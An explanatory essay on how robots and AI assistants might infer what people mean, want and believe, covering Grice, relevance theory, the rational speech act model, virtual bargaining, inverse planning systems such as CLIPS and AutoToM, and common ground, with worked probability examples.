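The writer has therefore implicated that the pupil is no good at philosophy. An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it, which the hearer works out from context. A hearer may grasp one intuitively, but Grice counts it as conversational only if an argument like the one above could replace the intuition. A similar argument works for the forks. A question about ability would be pointless in that situation, so the hearer takes the person's words as a request, which fits.

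Speakers can also cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. If you have run out of petrol and a passer-by says there is a garage round the corner, you will assume that as far as they know it may be open. They can add that they have no idea whether it is open without making their first statement false. A robot should therefore store what people say separately from what it concludes from their saying it, so that it can withdraw the conclusion and keep the statement.

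Grice considered whether we can expect speakers to follow these maxims because they have a kind of contract, like two people repairing a car together, but he gave up the idea because it doesn't fit quarrels or letters. He hoped to show instead that following the maxims is rational for anyone who wants what conversation can provide, though he was not sure he could. Davies (2000) argues that linguists have often misread the cooperative principle as a claim that people are cooperative in the everyday sense, when the recurring idea in Grice's work is rationality. Two hosts arguing about whether to wait for Tom can still rely on each other to be relevant.

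The maxims are hard to program because they leave so much open. Grice admits that "Be relevant" conceals problems he finds exceedingly difficult, such as what kinds of relevance there are and how people legitimately change the subject. He also accepts that several explanations may fit an odd remark equally well, in which case what the speaker implicated is indefinite. That may well be true of people, but it leaves a programmer without a rule for when a robot should stop looking for explanations.

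### Relevance without cooperation

Relevance theory keeps Grice's idea that hearers infer intentions, and differs from his account mainly in dropping the cooperative principle and the maxims. Wilson and Sperber argue that hearers don't need to assume speakers follow rules of conversation, because human minds look for relevance in everything, including sights and memories, and speakers take advantage of this.

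An input is more relevant, in this sense, the more worthwhile conclusions it allows a person to draw and the less effort it takes to process. In Wilson and Sperber's example, Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, phones her host to ask what is for dinner. "We are serving chicken" is more relevant to her than "We are serving meat", because she can conclude more from it. It is also more relevant than "Either we are serving chicken or (7² − 3) is not 46", which is logically equivalent to it but would require Mary to do arithmetic to find out whether she can eat.

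If you leave an empty glass where your host can see it, the host may conclude that you might like a drink. If you wave the glass at the host, you imply that there is something worth attending to, so the host can draw the stronger conclusion that you would like a drink. In general, an openly communicative act leads the hearer to expect that it is worth the effort of processing and is the most relevant one the speaker was able and willing to produce. The hearer tries interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first that meets this expectation. If someone asks a robot for forks with a stack of dinner plates in view, "dinner forks" should come to mind before "dessert forks", and since it makes good sense of the request, the robot has no reason to consider other interpretations.

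The two theories disagree about some cases, such as when somebody asks you a question and you pointedly say nothing. Wilson and Sperber hold that your silence can convey that you are unwilling to answer. On their reading of Grice, this message can't be an implicature, because implicatures depend on the assumption that the speaker is cooperating, and an unwilling speaker isn't. Relevance theory seems right about this case, since people do use silence to show that they are unwilling to answer.

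Relevance theory is harder to turn into a program. Wilson and Sperber deliberately treat relevance as a comparison rather than a number, because they doubt that people calculate one. This may be good psychology, but a robot's program must specify the order in which to consider interpretations and how much relevance is enough, and the theory relies on the human mind for both.

### The rational speech act model

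In the rational speech act model, which is probabilistic, speaker and listener each choose by reasoning about the other. The model covers much less than Grice's theory or relevance theory but gives exact predictions. Frank and Goodman (2012) introduced the basic version in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*. In their games, a speaker uses a single word to pick out one of several objects, and a listener guesses which one.

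The model has three layers. At the bottom is a literal listener, who knows only which objects each word is true of. If w is a word, o an object and |w| the number of objects that w is true of, then the literal listener's probability for o is

L₀(o | w) = 1 / |w| if w is true of o, and 0 otherwise.

Next comes a speaker who wants this literal listener to pick the right object. The usefulness of a word depends on how much probability it would lead the literal listener to put on that object, minus any cost of saying the word:

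U(w, o) = log L₀(o | w) − cost(w).

The speaker tends to choose more useful words, but not without exception:

S₁(w | o) = exp(α · U(w, o)) / Σ exp(α · U(w′, o)).

The sum runs over all available words w′. The number α measures the speaker's rationality, and a speaker with a higher α chooses the best word more reliably. A false word has a usefulness of minus infinity, so the speaker never uses it.

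At the top is the pragmatic listener, who reasons backwards from the word to the object with Bayes' rule:

L₁(o | w) = S₁(w | o) · P(o) / Σ S₁(w | o′) · P(o′).

The sum is over all objects o′. The prior, P(o), is how likely the speaker was, before saying anything, to refer to object o.

Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square lie on the table, and the available words are "blue", "green", "square" and "circle". All three objects have the same prior probability, no word carries a penalty, and α is 1. The speaker says "blue".

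The literal listener knows that two of the objects are blue and gives each a probability of 0.5. The pragmatic listener improves on this by considering what the speaker would have said about each object. With α at 1 and no costs, the speaker's probability for a true word is proportional to 1/|w|. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" each apply to two objects, so the speaker is equally likely to use either. For the blue circle, "blue" has a weight of 1/2 and "circle" a weight of 1, since there is only one circle. These weights add up to 3/2, so the speaker says "blue" with probability 1/3 and "circle" with probability 2/3.

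| Object the speaker means | says "blue" | says "green" | says "square" | says "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The pragmatic listener compares the entries in the "blue" column. Because the priors are equal, the probability of the blue square is 1/2 divided by the sum of 1/2 and 1/3, which is 0.6, and the probability of the blue circle is 0.4. The listener favors the square because somebody who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". This is a quantitative version of Grice's maxim of quantity. The conclusion is only tentative because a speaker with α at 1 often picks the less informative word. If α were 4, the probability of the blue square would be 0.89.

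### How well the model fits people

Frank and Goodman tested the model online with 745 people in the United States, who each did one trial. Everyone saw three objects and bet by dividing 100 points among the possible answers. The first group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group bet on which object a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". The third group learned only that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, and their bets provided the priors.

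The speaker predictions correlated with people's average bets at 0.98, and the listener predictions at 0.99. The priors alone hardly predicted what listeners did (0.19), so the words mattered. But many listener predictions were easy. If only one object is green and the speaker says "green", any sensible model predicts 100 for that object and 0 for the others. The correlation for listeners was 0.87 without the predictions of 0 and 100.

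Even that doesn't show that people reason about the speaker. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues repeated the games in 2021 and compared the full model with a literal listener who also used the priors. According to Linglib, a software library for linguistics, priors and literal meanings explained most of the correlation in the first two of three experiments. The worked example makes this less surprising, because reasoning about the speaker moves the answer there only from 0.5 to 0.6. A model without that reasoning would be slightly wrong on such trials and still correlate well overall.

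Averages can also hide differences in how individuals reason. An average bet of 60 on the blue square could mean that everyone bet 60, or that a fifth of the participants bet 100 and the rest split their points evenly. Mayn finds that people do reason differently about such games, and that partners anticipate and allow for these differences. A robot that treated every speaker as average would read too much into some people's words and too little into others'.

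### What the modeller has to supply

The model's answers depend heavily on what the modeller puts in, including the list of alternative utterances. If we remove "circle" from the vocabulary, a speaker who means the blue circle has to say "blue". The pragmatic listener then gives the circle a probability of 0.67 and the square 0.33, so the preferred answer flips even though the objects and the speaker's word are the same. In a laboratory game the list is fixed and shared, but a robot in a kitchen has to guess which alternatives the person considered, such as "forks, please", "the big forks" or saying nothing at all. *Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents* (Smith, Goodman and Frank, 2013) loosens part of the assumption that the list is fixed and shared, and extends the same kind of reasoning to learning and inventing words.

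The priors also need a source. If the blue circle is twice as likely to come up as either of the other objects, the probability that "blue" means the circle is 0.57. Frank and Goodman had no method for calculating priors in advance, so they asked people. That works for three shapes on a screen, but the robot would need to know how likely each thing in the house is to come up at that moment in the evening, which requires most of what we would call understanding the situation.

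The modeler also chooses how many layers of recursion to include. *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) describes three layers as standard for the basic model, but the mathematics allows more. A second speaker could reason about the pragmatic listener, and a second pragmatic listener about that speaker. In the worked example, these two extra layers raise the probability of the blue square from 0.6 to 0.64, and adding more never raises it above 0.67. The choice of alternatives and priors matters far more here, though depth could matter more with a higher α or a different set of objects.

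The basic model cannot derive some implicatures even with suitable alternatives and priors. Grice imagines a reviewer who writes that Miss X "produced a series of sounds" corresponding closely to the score of a song, instead of writing that she "sang" it. The reader concludes that the singing was dreadful. In the basic model, if both phrases are literally true of good and bad singing alike, the longer phrase takes more effort in both cases, so a listener learns nothing from the choice. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2015), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, note that modellers have found ways to handle such cases. They consider certain implicatures inside larger sentences a more fundamental challenge, because the difficulty comes from the architecture of the models. For example, people understand the "some" in "some or all of the guests" as "some but not all", even though "some"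 literally covers "all".

The basic model also assumes that speakers want only to inform, with as little effort as possible. A speaker like that who wanted forks would just shout "Forks!" According to the workshop abstract *Social inferencing in communication*, politeness and dominance affect how direct people are, and friends often leave things vague to give each other room for interpretation. Somebody who asks a robot whether it could get the forks may just be used to being polite.

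### Virtual bargaining

Every layer of the rational speech act model assumes that the speaker and the listener already agree on what words mean, such as which things "blue" describes. If they reached that agreement by talking, they needed other words whose meanings they had already agreed on. Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, sees a threat of circularity here, because communication depends on countless momentary agreements about what signals mean, and people seem to need communication to reach agreements.

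Chater proposes that people can agree without negotiating if each can work out what they would have agreed on. He calls this virtual bargaining. Each partner starts from what both know, including the available signals, the possible messages and what they want to achieve. Each then works out how they would have matched signals to messages if they had discussed it beforehand. If the choice is obvious, both can act on it straight away.

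Planning involves a similar circle. What I should do depends on what you expect me to do, which depends on what you think I will do. In Chater's account, both partners avoid this circle by asking what *we* should do and then each doing their own part.

An experiment by Jennifer Misyak and colleagues, which Chater describes, tests this with a signal that has no established meaning. Each of three boxes contains either a banana, which earns both players points, or a scorpion, which loses them many points. One player, the sender, sees what is inside but can communicate only by placing a single token on one box. The other, the receiver, then decides which boxes to open. A computer pairs players anonymously and at random on every trial, so they can't build a private code.

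With one banana and two scorpions, senders put the token on the box with the banana. The players could have used any of six one-to-one codes, such as always marking the box to the right of the banana, but nobody expects a stranger to think of that. With two bananas and one scorpion, senders typically switch at once and mark the scorpion, and receivers open the other two boxes, so the token's meaning reverses without any discussion. Virtual bargaining explains the switch. If the players had been able to talk, they would have agreed on the code that gets them both bananas instead of one.

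Senders seem to take into account what the receiver can do and what the receiver knows. A simpler explanation, that people mark whichever box is the odd one out, also fits both results, but it fails when both players know that the receiver can open only one box. The scorpion is still the odd one out, yet senders now typically mark a banana, since revealing where both bananas are no longer helps. Senders also mark the scorpion much less often when they know that there are two bananas and that the receiver doesn't know this.

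The basic rational speech act model can't produce this reversal. If the token literally means "banana here", a speaker will never put it on a scorpion, because that would be false. If it has no literal meaning, the literal listener learns nothing from it, so every box is an equally good place for it and the layers above can't infer a meaning either.

Chater's account also differs from Grice's on cooperation. Two archenemies playing the banana game could both understand that the token means "banana here" and both expect the sender to use it to deceive. To work out the meaning, they only need to ask what they would have agreed on if they had been cooperating. A robot could use the same reasoning to understand a salesman without believing him.

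### What it would take to simulate the bargain

Virtual bargaining avoids the circularity only if both partners imagine the same agreement, so they need similar minds instead of a prior conversation. Two strangers in the banana game know without asking that "mark the banana" is simpler than "mark the box to the right of it". Chater argues that shared biases like these save people from searching through an enormous number of possible codes. Humans can take much of this for granted because they have similar brains and upbringings, but a machine would have to be designed with these biases or learn them.

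When interpreting each other, the partners must also leave out anything that only one of them knows. In one of Chater's examples, a woman at a crowded conference sees a colleague arrive, points to her own name badge and gestures through the crowd. The colleague understands that the registration desk is over there. In an empty hall, where both could see the desk, the same gesture would look like an officious order to go and register. The gesture helps only because both women know that the newcomer can't see the desk. Similarly, the robot in the kitchen may have seen that half the forks are in the dishwasher when the person hasn't. It should interpret the person's vague nod towards the drawer without using that knowledge, and use it only afterwards to decide where to go.

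Chater acknowledges that no current theory of bargaining is good enough to explain how people reach agreements. Game theory has difficulty even when two people trade a single good and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Communication is easier because both sides usually want to be understood, but status, reputation and past favours can still affect what people would agree on. Chater thinks that explaining agreement in general is probably no easier than understanding human intelligence as a whole.

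A machine may not need to work out every sentence from scratch, though, because people reuse improvisations that succeed. In charades, a gesture that once conveyed "King Kong" can be simplified and reused for other film monsters, and Chater thinks that languages grew out of long chains of such reuse. Language models learn from the resulting patterns. He accepts that this kind of statistical learning could partly explain how people reuse old conventions, but in 2023 he did not think it would cope with new ones. Current models would have to be tested to find out whether it does. The phrase "could you" is an old convention, so it was reasonable for the engineer to add it to the codebook. The entry records an inference people have made so often that they rarely need to think about it, but the robot still needs to be able to make that inference itself for the evening when the technician comes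 to test its arm.

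## How can a machine infer what a person wants and believes?

People show what they want through their actions as well as their words. If someone carries six plates out of the kitchen, a robot can infer that they are probably setting a table for six and may need forks, even before they ask. Researchers use the term "plan recognition" for the task of working out a person's plan from a few observed actions.

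A machine can infer a person's goal using a library of plans. The designers write down how people usually reach each goal, and the program looks for entries that match what it has seen so far. Such libraries grow quickly because people do things in different orders. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) used one for a version of their cooking robot that had to recognise 30 recipes. The library held 10,000 action sequences for each recipe, since a cook may pour the oats before or after the milk. A classifier that learned from these sequences identified the right recipe for 86.8 per cent of those held back for testing, but it could not recognise any recipe outside the 30.

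A planner, which is a program that works out which actions would reach a given goal, can replace the library. A robot needs one anyway for its own work. Mirsky and colleagues describe methods that use existing planners to evaluate each goal a person might have. If the quickest way to lay the table starts with carrying plates to the dining room, and the person is doing that, then laying the table is a good guess.

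Inverse planning turns such guesses into probabilities. Planning runs from a goal to actions, and inverse planning runs backwards from the actions to the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as a model of how people understand each other. The observer starts with a prior, P(g), which is how likely each goal g was before the person did anything. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by the probability of each observed action under that goal:

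P(g | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(g) · P(a₁ | g) · … · P(aₙ | g).

The sign ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1 over all the goals.

To get the probability of an action, the observer assumes that people act more or less rationally. The usual formula is the Boltzmann policy:

P(a | g) = exp(−β · Q(a, g)) / Σ exp(−β · Q(a′, g)).

Here Q(a, g) is the expected cost of reaching the goal if the person begins with action a, and the sum runs over all available actions. The number β measures rationality, as α does for word choice in the rational speech act model. A person with a β of 0 acts at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably the person chooses the action with the lowest Q.

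### Two steps and a remark

Suppose the person with the plates is heading for either the dining room (goal A) or the garden (goal B), and the robot assigns equal probability to each. The dining room is straight to the left, and the garden door is ahead and to the left. The hall floor is tiled, and from each tile the person can step left or ahead.

Stepping ahead wastes two steps if the person is going to the dining room (goal A), because they have to come back, but the order of steps makes no difference if they are going to the garden (goal B). If each step costs 1 and β is 1, the person steps left with a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, when the goal is the dining room and 0.50 when it is the garden.

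The person takes two steps to the left and then says "It's getting cold", which could be about the food or the evening air. Suppose the person would say this with probability 0.6 if they want to eat indoors and 0.1 if they want to eat in the garden.

| What the robot observes | Probability under A | Probability under B | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 0.50 |
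| A step to the left | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Another step to the left | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| "It's getting cold" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

After the first step, for example, the probability of A is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50), or 0.64. Although the remark is ambiguous, it is stronger evidence than the two steps together. It multiplies the odds in favour of the dining room by six, while the steps multiply them by about three. Only the ratio between the remark's two probabilities matters, so a much rarer remark with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.01 would have had the same effect.

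The choice of β makes a large difference when people do something odd. If the person had first stepped ahead, perhaps to get round the dog, the probability of the dining room would have dropped to 0.19, and three steps to the left would have made it the most likely destination again. With a β of 3, the robot would have expected the person to be very efficient, so the same detour would have dropped the probability below 0.01, and the robot would have needed to see eight steps to the left to return to its correct guess.

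### When the person is mistaken

So far the robot has assumed that the person knows where everything is. Now suppose the forks are in the dishwasher, but the person thinks they are in the drawer, which is in the opposite direction. The drawer contains the corkscrew. The person walks towards the drawer.

This robot treats each step as a move away from the forks, which has a probability of 0.12 if the person wants forks and 0.88 if they want the corkscrew. After two steps, it assigns a probability of 98 per cent to the person wanting the corkscrew. Watching for longer only raises that probability.

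The robot can avoid this mistake by considering combinations of a desire and a belief. Suppose it starts out 80 per cent sure that the person believes the forks are in the drawer. After the same two steps, the probability that the person wants forks is 45 per cent, so the robot is still unsure. But it has learned that if the person does want forks, they almost certainly think the forks are in the drawer. If they then mutter "forks", the robot knows both what they want and that they won't find it there.

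### The food-truck experiments

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested whether people make joint inferences of this kind. In their animations, a student leaves an office to find lunch at a Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican food truck. The campus has only two parking spots for the trucks. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot.

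The student walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats Korean food. People who watch this conclude that the student likes Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. No Mexican truck appears in the scene, so a program that looks only for the object someone is walking towards could not reach this conclusion.

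The model reaches it by inverting a partially observable Markov decision process, which is a standard description of an agent that plans while seeing only part of the world. For a single action A, the calculation is

P(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) · P(B₁ | P, B₀) · P(P | S) · P(B₀, D, S).

The rightmost term is the prior over the student's initial beliefs B₀, desires D and the situation S. Moving left, the next term gives what the student sees, P, in that situation, which depends on the line of sight. The term after that gives the updated beliefs B₁, and the leftmost term uses the Boltzmann rule to give the action that someone with those beliefs and desires would choose.

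In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. The model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When the researchers grouped the scenarios into seven types and averaged within each, the correlations rose to 0.97 and 0.91. For a version of the model in which the student always knows where the trucks are, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. So leaving out false beliefs also made the model worse at inferring what the student wanted, as it did for the robot and the corkscrew.

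The score for desires is less impressive than it looks because people's ratings of desires hardly varied within a scenario type. The model mostly had to get seven patterns right, and it predicted almost none of the remaining variation. A simple formula based on how the student moved, with ten weights fitted to the ratings, matched the full model's score on beliefs (0.77).

The second experiment provides stronger evidence. 176 people saw only the path and had to work out where three food carts were. They knew that the walker preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. In one case, the walker sees the north spot, goes to look at the west one and returns north. Most people concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart, presumably closed, was in the west. The model's correlation with participants' judgements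 was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement formula, even though the formula now had 48 fitted weights.

### Adding language: CLIPS

The student in these experiments never speaks or gets help. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) added speech and assistance in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. Their system, CLIPS, treats the situation as an assistance game, in which only the person knows the goal at the start. In one of its household problems, a person puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to infer that the person wants three of each.

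CLIPS does this in four stages.

1. It makes a joint plan for every goal the person might have. The plan covers both the person's actions and the assistant's, and CLIPS assumes that the person has such a plan in mind and expects the assistant to do its part. This resembles Chater's idea that partners ask what *we* should do, and it saves each side from reasoning endlessly about the other. The Boltzmann policy then gives the probability of each action under the plan.

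2. It works out how likely the person's words are under each plan. CLIPS looks several steps ahead in the plan, picks out the actions worth mentioning and forms short commands from them, such as "you fetch three forks and three knives". A language model then estimates how probable the person's actual words would be as a way of expressing each command. The researchers prompted it with 12 or 18 examples of commands and matching sentences. It never has to say what the person wants.

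3. It updates its beliefs. For each goal, CLIPS multiplies the current probability by the likelihood of what the person did and of what they said, as in the table above. Plans for one, two or four places fit the three plates less well, so they lose probability.

4. It chooses how to help. For each action open to it, CLIPS calculates the expected cost of reaching every goal, weighted by how probable the goal is, and takes the action with the lowest average.

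The last stage lets the assistant do something useful before it is sure of the goal. In a puzzle with coloured doors, the person asks for "the red door", but there are two red doors. One leads to a single gem the person might want, and the other leads to two. CLIPS unlocks the second because this will probably help.

At the third stage, the assistant can mislead itself by treating its own actions as evidence of the person's goal, an easy mistake because the joint plan includes those actions. Suppose the assistant has stood still so far. If the person's goal required help, a joint plan for it would have had the assistant moving by now, so standing still looks like evidence that the person needs no help, and the assistant goes on standing still. With the numbers from the hall (0.88 for standing still if the person needs no help, 0.12 if they do), three idle moves would make it more than 99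 per cent sure that the person needs no help.

An outsider watching two people cooperate can learn from both of them, but an assistant can't learn what a person wants from its own actions, because they came from its own decisions and not from the person's plan. CLIPS handles this with the "do-operator" from the mathematics of causation, which marks an action as an intervention and cuts its link to possible causes. The actions still count as changes to the world. If the robot has already brought two forks, the plan needs one fewer trip, but the robot can't infer from that trip how many guests are coming.

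### How well CLIPS did

The puzzle with the doors had 30 problems. In each, the person wanted one of four gems and gave a single instruction. For comparison, 100 people each judged 15 of the problems.

| Who or what inferred the goal | Probability given to the true goal |
|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 |
| People | 0.67 |
| CLIPS with words only | 0.55 |
| CLIPS with actions only | 0.31 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 |

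Guessing among four gems would score 0.25, so actions alone helped little, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could process images, was close to chance. A perfect score was impossible because some problems were ambiguous. CLIPS's inferences had a correlation of 0.93 with people's average judgements. On 25 household problems, each with 6 to 12 possible goals, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, but the researchers did not collect human judgements for those problems.

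These results are now dated. GPT-4V is from 2023, and it received only the last frame of each animation, while people saw the whole animation. CLIPS relied on language models that were already old, and OpenAI withdrew one of them in January 2024, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. The division of labour has lasted: a language model interprets the words, and a separate program tracks the probabilities.

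### Letting a language model supply the hypotheses

CLIPS needed a list of goals, and its designers chose by hand which actions were worth mentioning. Systems from 2025 leave more of this work to the language model. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) used GPT-4o to propose 20 hypotheses about what a person likes to eat and to estimate how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis. A few lines of arithmetic then applied Bayes' rule.

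They tested the system, LAIP, on a version of the food-truck task. Someone walks past a Chinese restaurant to a room where they can see that the Japanese one is closed, then goes back and eats Chinese food. LAIP gave a probability of 48 per cent to the best explanation, that the person prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o on its own gave it 1 per cent, or 12 per cent when prompted to reason step by step. Two other prompting methods raised the probability that the person liked Chinese food best, because the person ended up eating it.

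Applying Bayes' rule outside the language model helped weaker models most. Gelpí and colleagues tried seven models on ten paths. The results from all seven correlated significantly with those of an ideal observer when the calculation was done separately, but only three models' results did when the models had to apply Bayes' rule themselves. GPT-4o did about equally well either way, so this particular advantage may disappear as models improve.

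A second test shows why it helps to ask what a person could have done instead. Carol wants to book a restaurant for Alice's birthday and has seen Alice choose food four times. On three occasions illness, the location or a limited choice kept Alice from eating what she likes, and on the fourth she chose Thai. LAIP assigned a combined probability of 37 per cent to Thai and Indian food, two of Alice's true preferences. The model on its own assigned them 5 per cent, and its answer was that she liked plain or comforting food.

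*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model to choose which mental states to consider. In one story, a florist named Kavya sees some fresh roses, a monkey nibbles them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. To infer whether she believes the roses are fresh, AutoToM starts with their state, what she sees and what she believes, but these give a probability of only 50 per cent. It then adds her action and her goal, which help because a florist who wanted a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she knew a monkey had chewed.

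AutoToM adds a variable only if this reduces its uncertainty by more than a fixed penalty for complexity. If its uncertainty is still too high, it also considers an earlier moment of the story. On five sets of theory-of-mind questions it averaged 81 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-4o, the model it ran on. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, also from 2025, describes a planner that likewise uses a language model to estimate action likelihoods and selects the hypothesis that accumulates the most support.

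### Asking instead of guessing

CLIPS could not ask questions, and its designers named this as an important next step. Ghose and colleagues built a cooking robot that can. In the main version of their method, BALI, a language model proposes dishes that fit what the person has said and done, scores them, and adds or drops dishes as the cooking goes on, rather than working from a fixed list of goals. This is looser than inverse planning, because the scores come from the language model's judgement and not from a calculation of what a rational cook would do.

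With BALI, a robot asks a question only when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds a penalty for interrupting. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which we can scale from 0, when the robot is certain of the goal, to 1, when all goals are equally likely. In the example of the hall, the robot's uncertainty would be 0.80 after the two steps and 0.29 after the remark. If the penalty were 0.5, the robot would ask after the steps but not after the remark. The penalty is highest just after a question and then falls, which keeps the robot from asking too often.

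To choose a question, BALI estimates how much uncertainty would remain after each possible answer. Asking "Should the dish be warm or chilled?" helps if the candidates are oatmeal and a fruit parfait, but not if they are two hot soups.

In 967 simulated sessions, a small language model working alone took 13.1 unnecessary steps on average, in recipes that needed about 23 steps. BALI took 4.9 without asking questions. With a larger language model and about two questions per session on average, it took 3.1. But the simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, and the researchers ran only three trials with a real robot. In one, a person asked for "something quick" and began making a smoothie, and the robot started blending before the person had all the ingredients.

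People can also correct a machine's wrong inferences. SAMI, an agent that introduces students on an online course to each other, has served more than 11,000 of them. It might read "I am an AI researcher in Atlanta, but I was born in Seoul" and record Seoul as the student's home. In *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Kim, Islam and Goel propose a second layer that would find the step that caused such an error, correct the record and explain the change to the student. This requires a record that can be corrected, which is also why Mirsky and colleagues favour explicit models of the partner.

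### People who do not plan well

Inverse planning assumes that people choose efficient means to their ends, but psychologists have shown over decades of research that they often don't. The parameter β allows for some of these mistakes, but it treats them as random, with worse mistakes being less likely. Many human errors follow a pattern. For example, someone who moves the forks to a new drawer may still go to the old one every evening for a week.

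Baker and colleagues reply that walking to food is an old and simple task, which people may well do efficiently. They add that their model describes how observers think, so if observers assume that others are rational even when they aren't, a model built on that assumption describes them correctly. This is a fair defence of a psychological theory, but it doesn't help the robot, which has to infer what the person really wants. The experiment also shows little about how the method handles odd behaviour, because the researchers left out five scenarios in which no rational agent would have acted as the student did.

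Sometimes a person who looks irrational has preferences that the planner doesn't account for. A guest may take the long way to the dining room to avoid an uncle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allowed for a mild case of this by giving CLIPS four cost functions for the puzzle, in case the person preferred to leave more of the work to the assistant. CLIPS also considered 33 values of β, from 1/8 to 32, so that it could infer how efficient someone was from their behaviour.

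In their introduction to the workshop volume, Alon and colleagues point out that trust, reputation and the fear of exclusion shape human reasoning. They also argue that biases can be useful because they save time in working out what others will do. This is plausible for familiar partners, since someone who has lived with a person for years doesn't need to compare four cost functions to tell what that person wants.

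### Goals nobody listed

Bayes' rule distributes all the probability among the goals on the list, so the result gives no sign that the right goal is missing. The robot in the hall gave the dining room a probability of 95 per cent, but its list had only two destinations. Suppose the person might also be taking the plates to a neighbour whose door is next to the dining room. If this goal starts out just as likely as the dining room and fits the steps and the remark equally well, the probability of the dining room falls to 49 per cent.

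Language models ease this problem because they can propose goals that no designer thought of, but they can also propose bad ones. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes includes irrelevant hypotheses and that its language model estimates likelihoods inaccurately when several hypotheses are similar. Gelpí and colleagues warn that a model may suggest stereotypes, which the calculation could then reinforce. For example, a robot might guess a guest's favourite dish from their name, serve it, and treat the guest's polite eating as confirmation.

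The goal may also change. Baker and colleagues assumed that desires stay the same throughout a scene, and Ghose and colleagues tested BALI only on people who kept to one recipe. If the hosts decide halfway through to move dinner indoors, their earlier steps towards the garden become misleading, and the robot has to recognise that it should disregard them.

### Too many possible worlds

The simplest way to apply Bayes' rule is to go through every possibility, as CLIPS did. This works for four gems. The second food-cart experiment had 24 possible worlds, because there were six ways to place the three carts and, for each of these, four combinations of open and closed for the two carts that could be closed. With ten carts, nine of which could be closed, there would be about 1.9 billion possible worlds, and the model would need a plan for each.

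*Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) describes the result as finely tuned systems that each work only in very specific situations. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that optimal planning with incomplete information is intractable in general, although approximate methods can handle problems with millions of states.

Practical systems save computation by ignoring unlikely hypotheses. When deciding how to help, CLIPS ignored goals with a probability below 2 per cent. AutoToM discards unlikely hypotheses early, and without this step it used 53 per cent more text for about the same accuracy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest keeping a limited sample of hypotheses and revising it as evidence arrives, which concentrates computation on the likely ones. With any of these methods, a system may drop the right hypothesis before the decisive evidence appears.

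Language models reduce the number of hypotheses to consider, but each one takes more computation, because LAIP calls the model separately for every hypothesis at every step. Even with the smaller of its two language models and a plan that looked only two moves ahead, BALI took 12 to 14 seconds per step in trials with a real robot, long enough for a person who wants forks to fetch them without help.

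## How do partners establish that they have understood each other?

A robot that is only 76 per cent sure where the plates are going can watch for longer or ask "Dining room?" People constantly check like this, and each successful check adds to their common ground, which is what both partners know or assume and take each other to know or assume. In *Common Ground*, the philosopher Stalnaker (2002) starts from a simple version in which something is common ground if everyone in the conversation believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end.

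Partners can rely on shared information only if each knows that the other has it. *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2024) gives an example in which Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know that she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If Fred asks Barney "Where shall we take her?", he can't expect to be understood, though he could if Betty had sent a single email to both of them.

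The same thing can happen in the kitchen, where the person put half the forks in the dishwasher and the robot has since seen them there. Each knows where the forks are but assumes the other doesn't, so the person can't just say "Bring the others too", and the robot may interrupt to tell the person where they are. If the person saw the robot look without the robot noticing, the person could risk the short request, but the robot would still interrupt. So the second and third layers of belief can matter as well as the first.

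Nobody can store an endless stack of such layers. In *Common Ground*, the psychologist Clark (2025) calculates that even four layers come to 30 propositions for two people and more than 11,000 for a group of ten. A more practical solution is to store the event that made the information public, an idea that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. In Stalnaker's example, two people are sitting in a room when the lights go out. Each can tell that the other has noticed, so the power cut immediately becomes common ground. A remark made openly, face to face, works the same way, and a robot could store it as one entry recording who said it and who was listening.

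Partners can also be wrong about what is common ground. Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, studied chat logs in which volunteers helped strangers with the Ubuntu operating system. One helper assumed that the other person could use "cd", the command for changing directories, and joked that this step should be easy. A few messages later, the other person asked what to type for that step.

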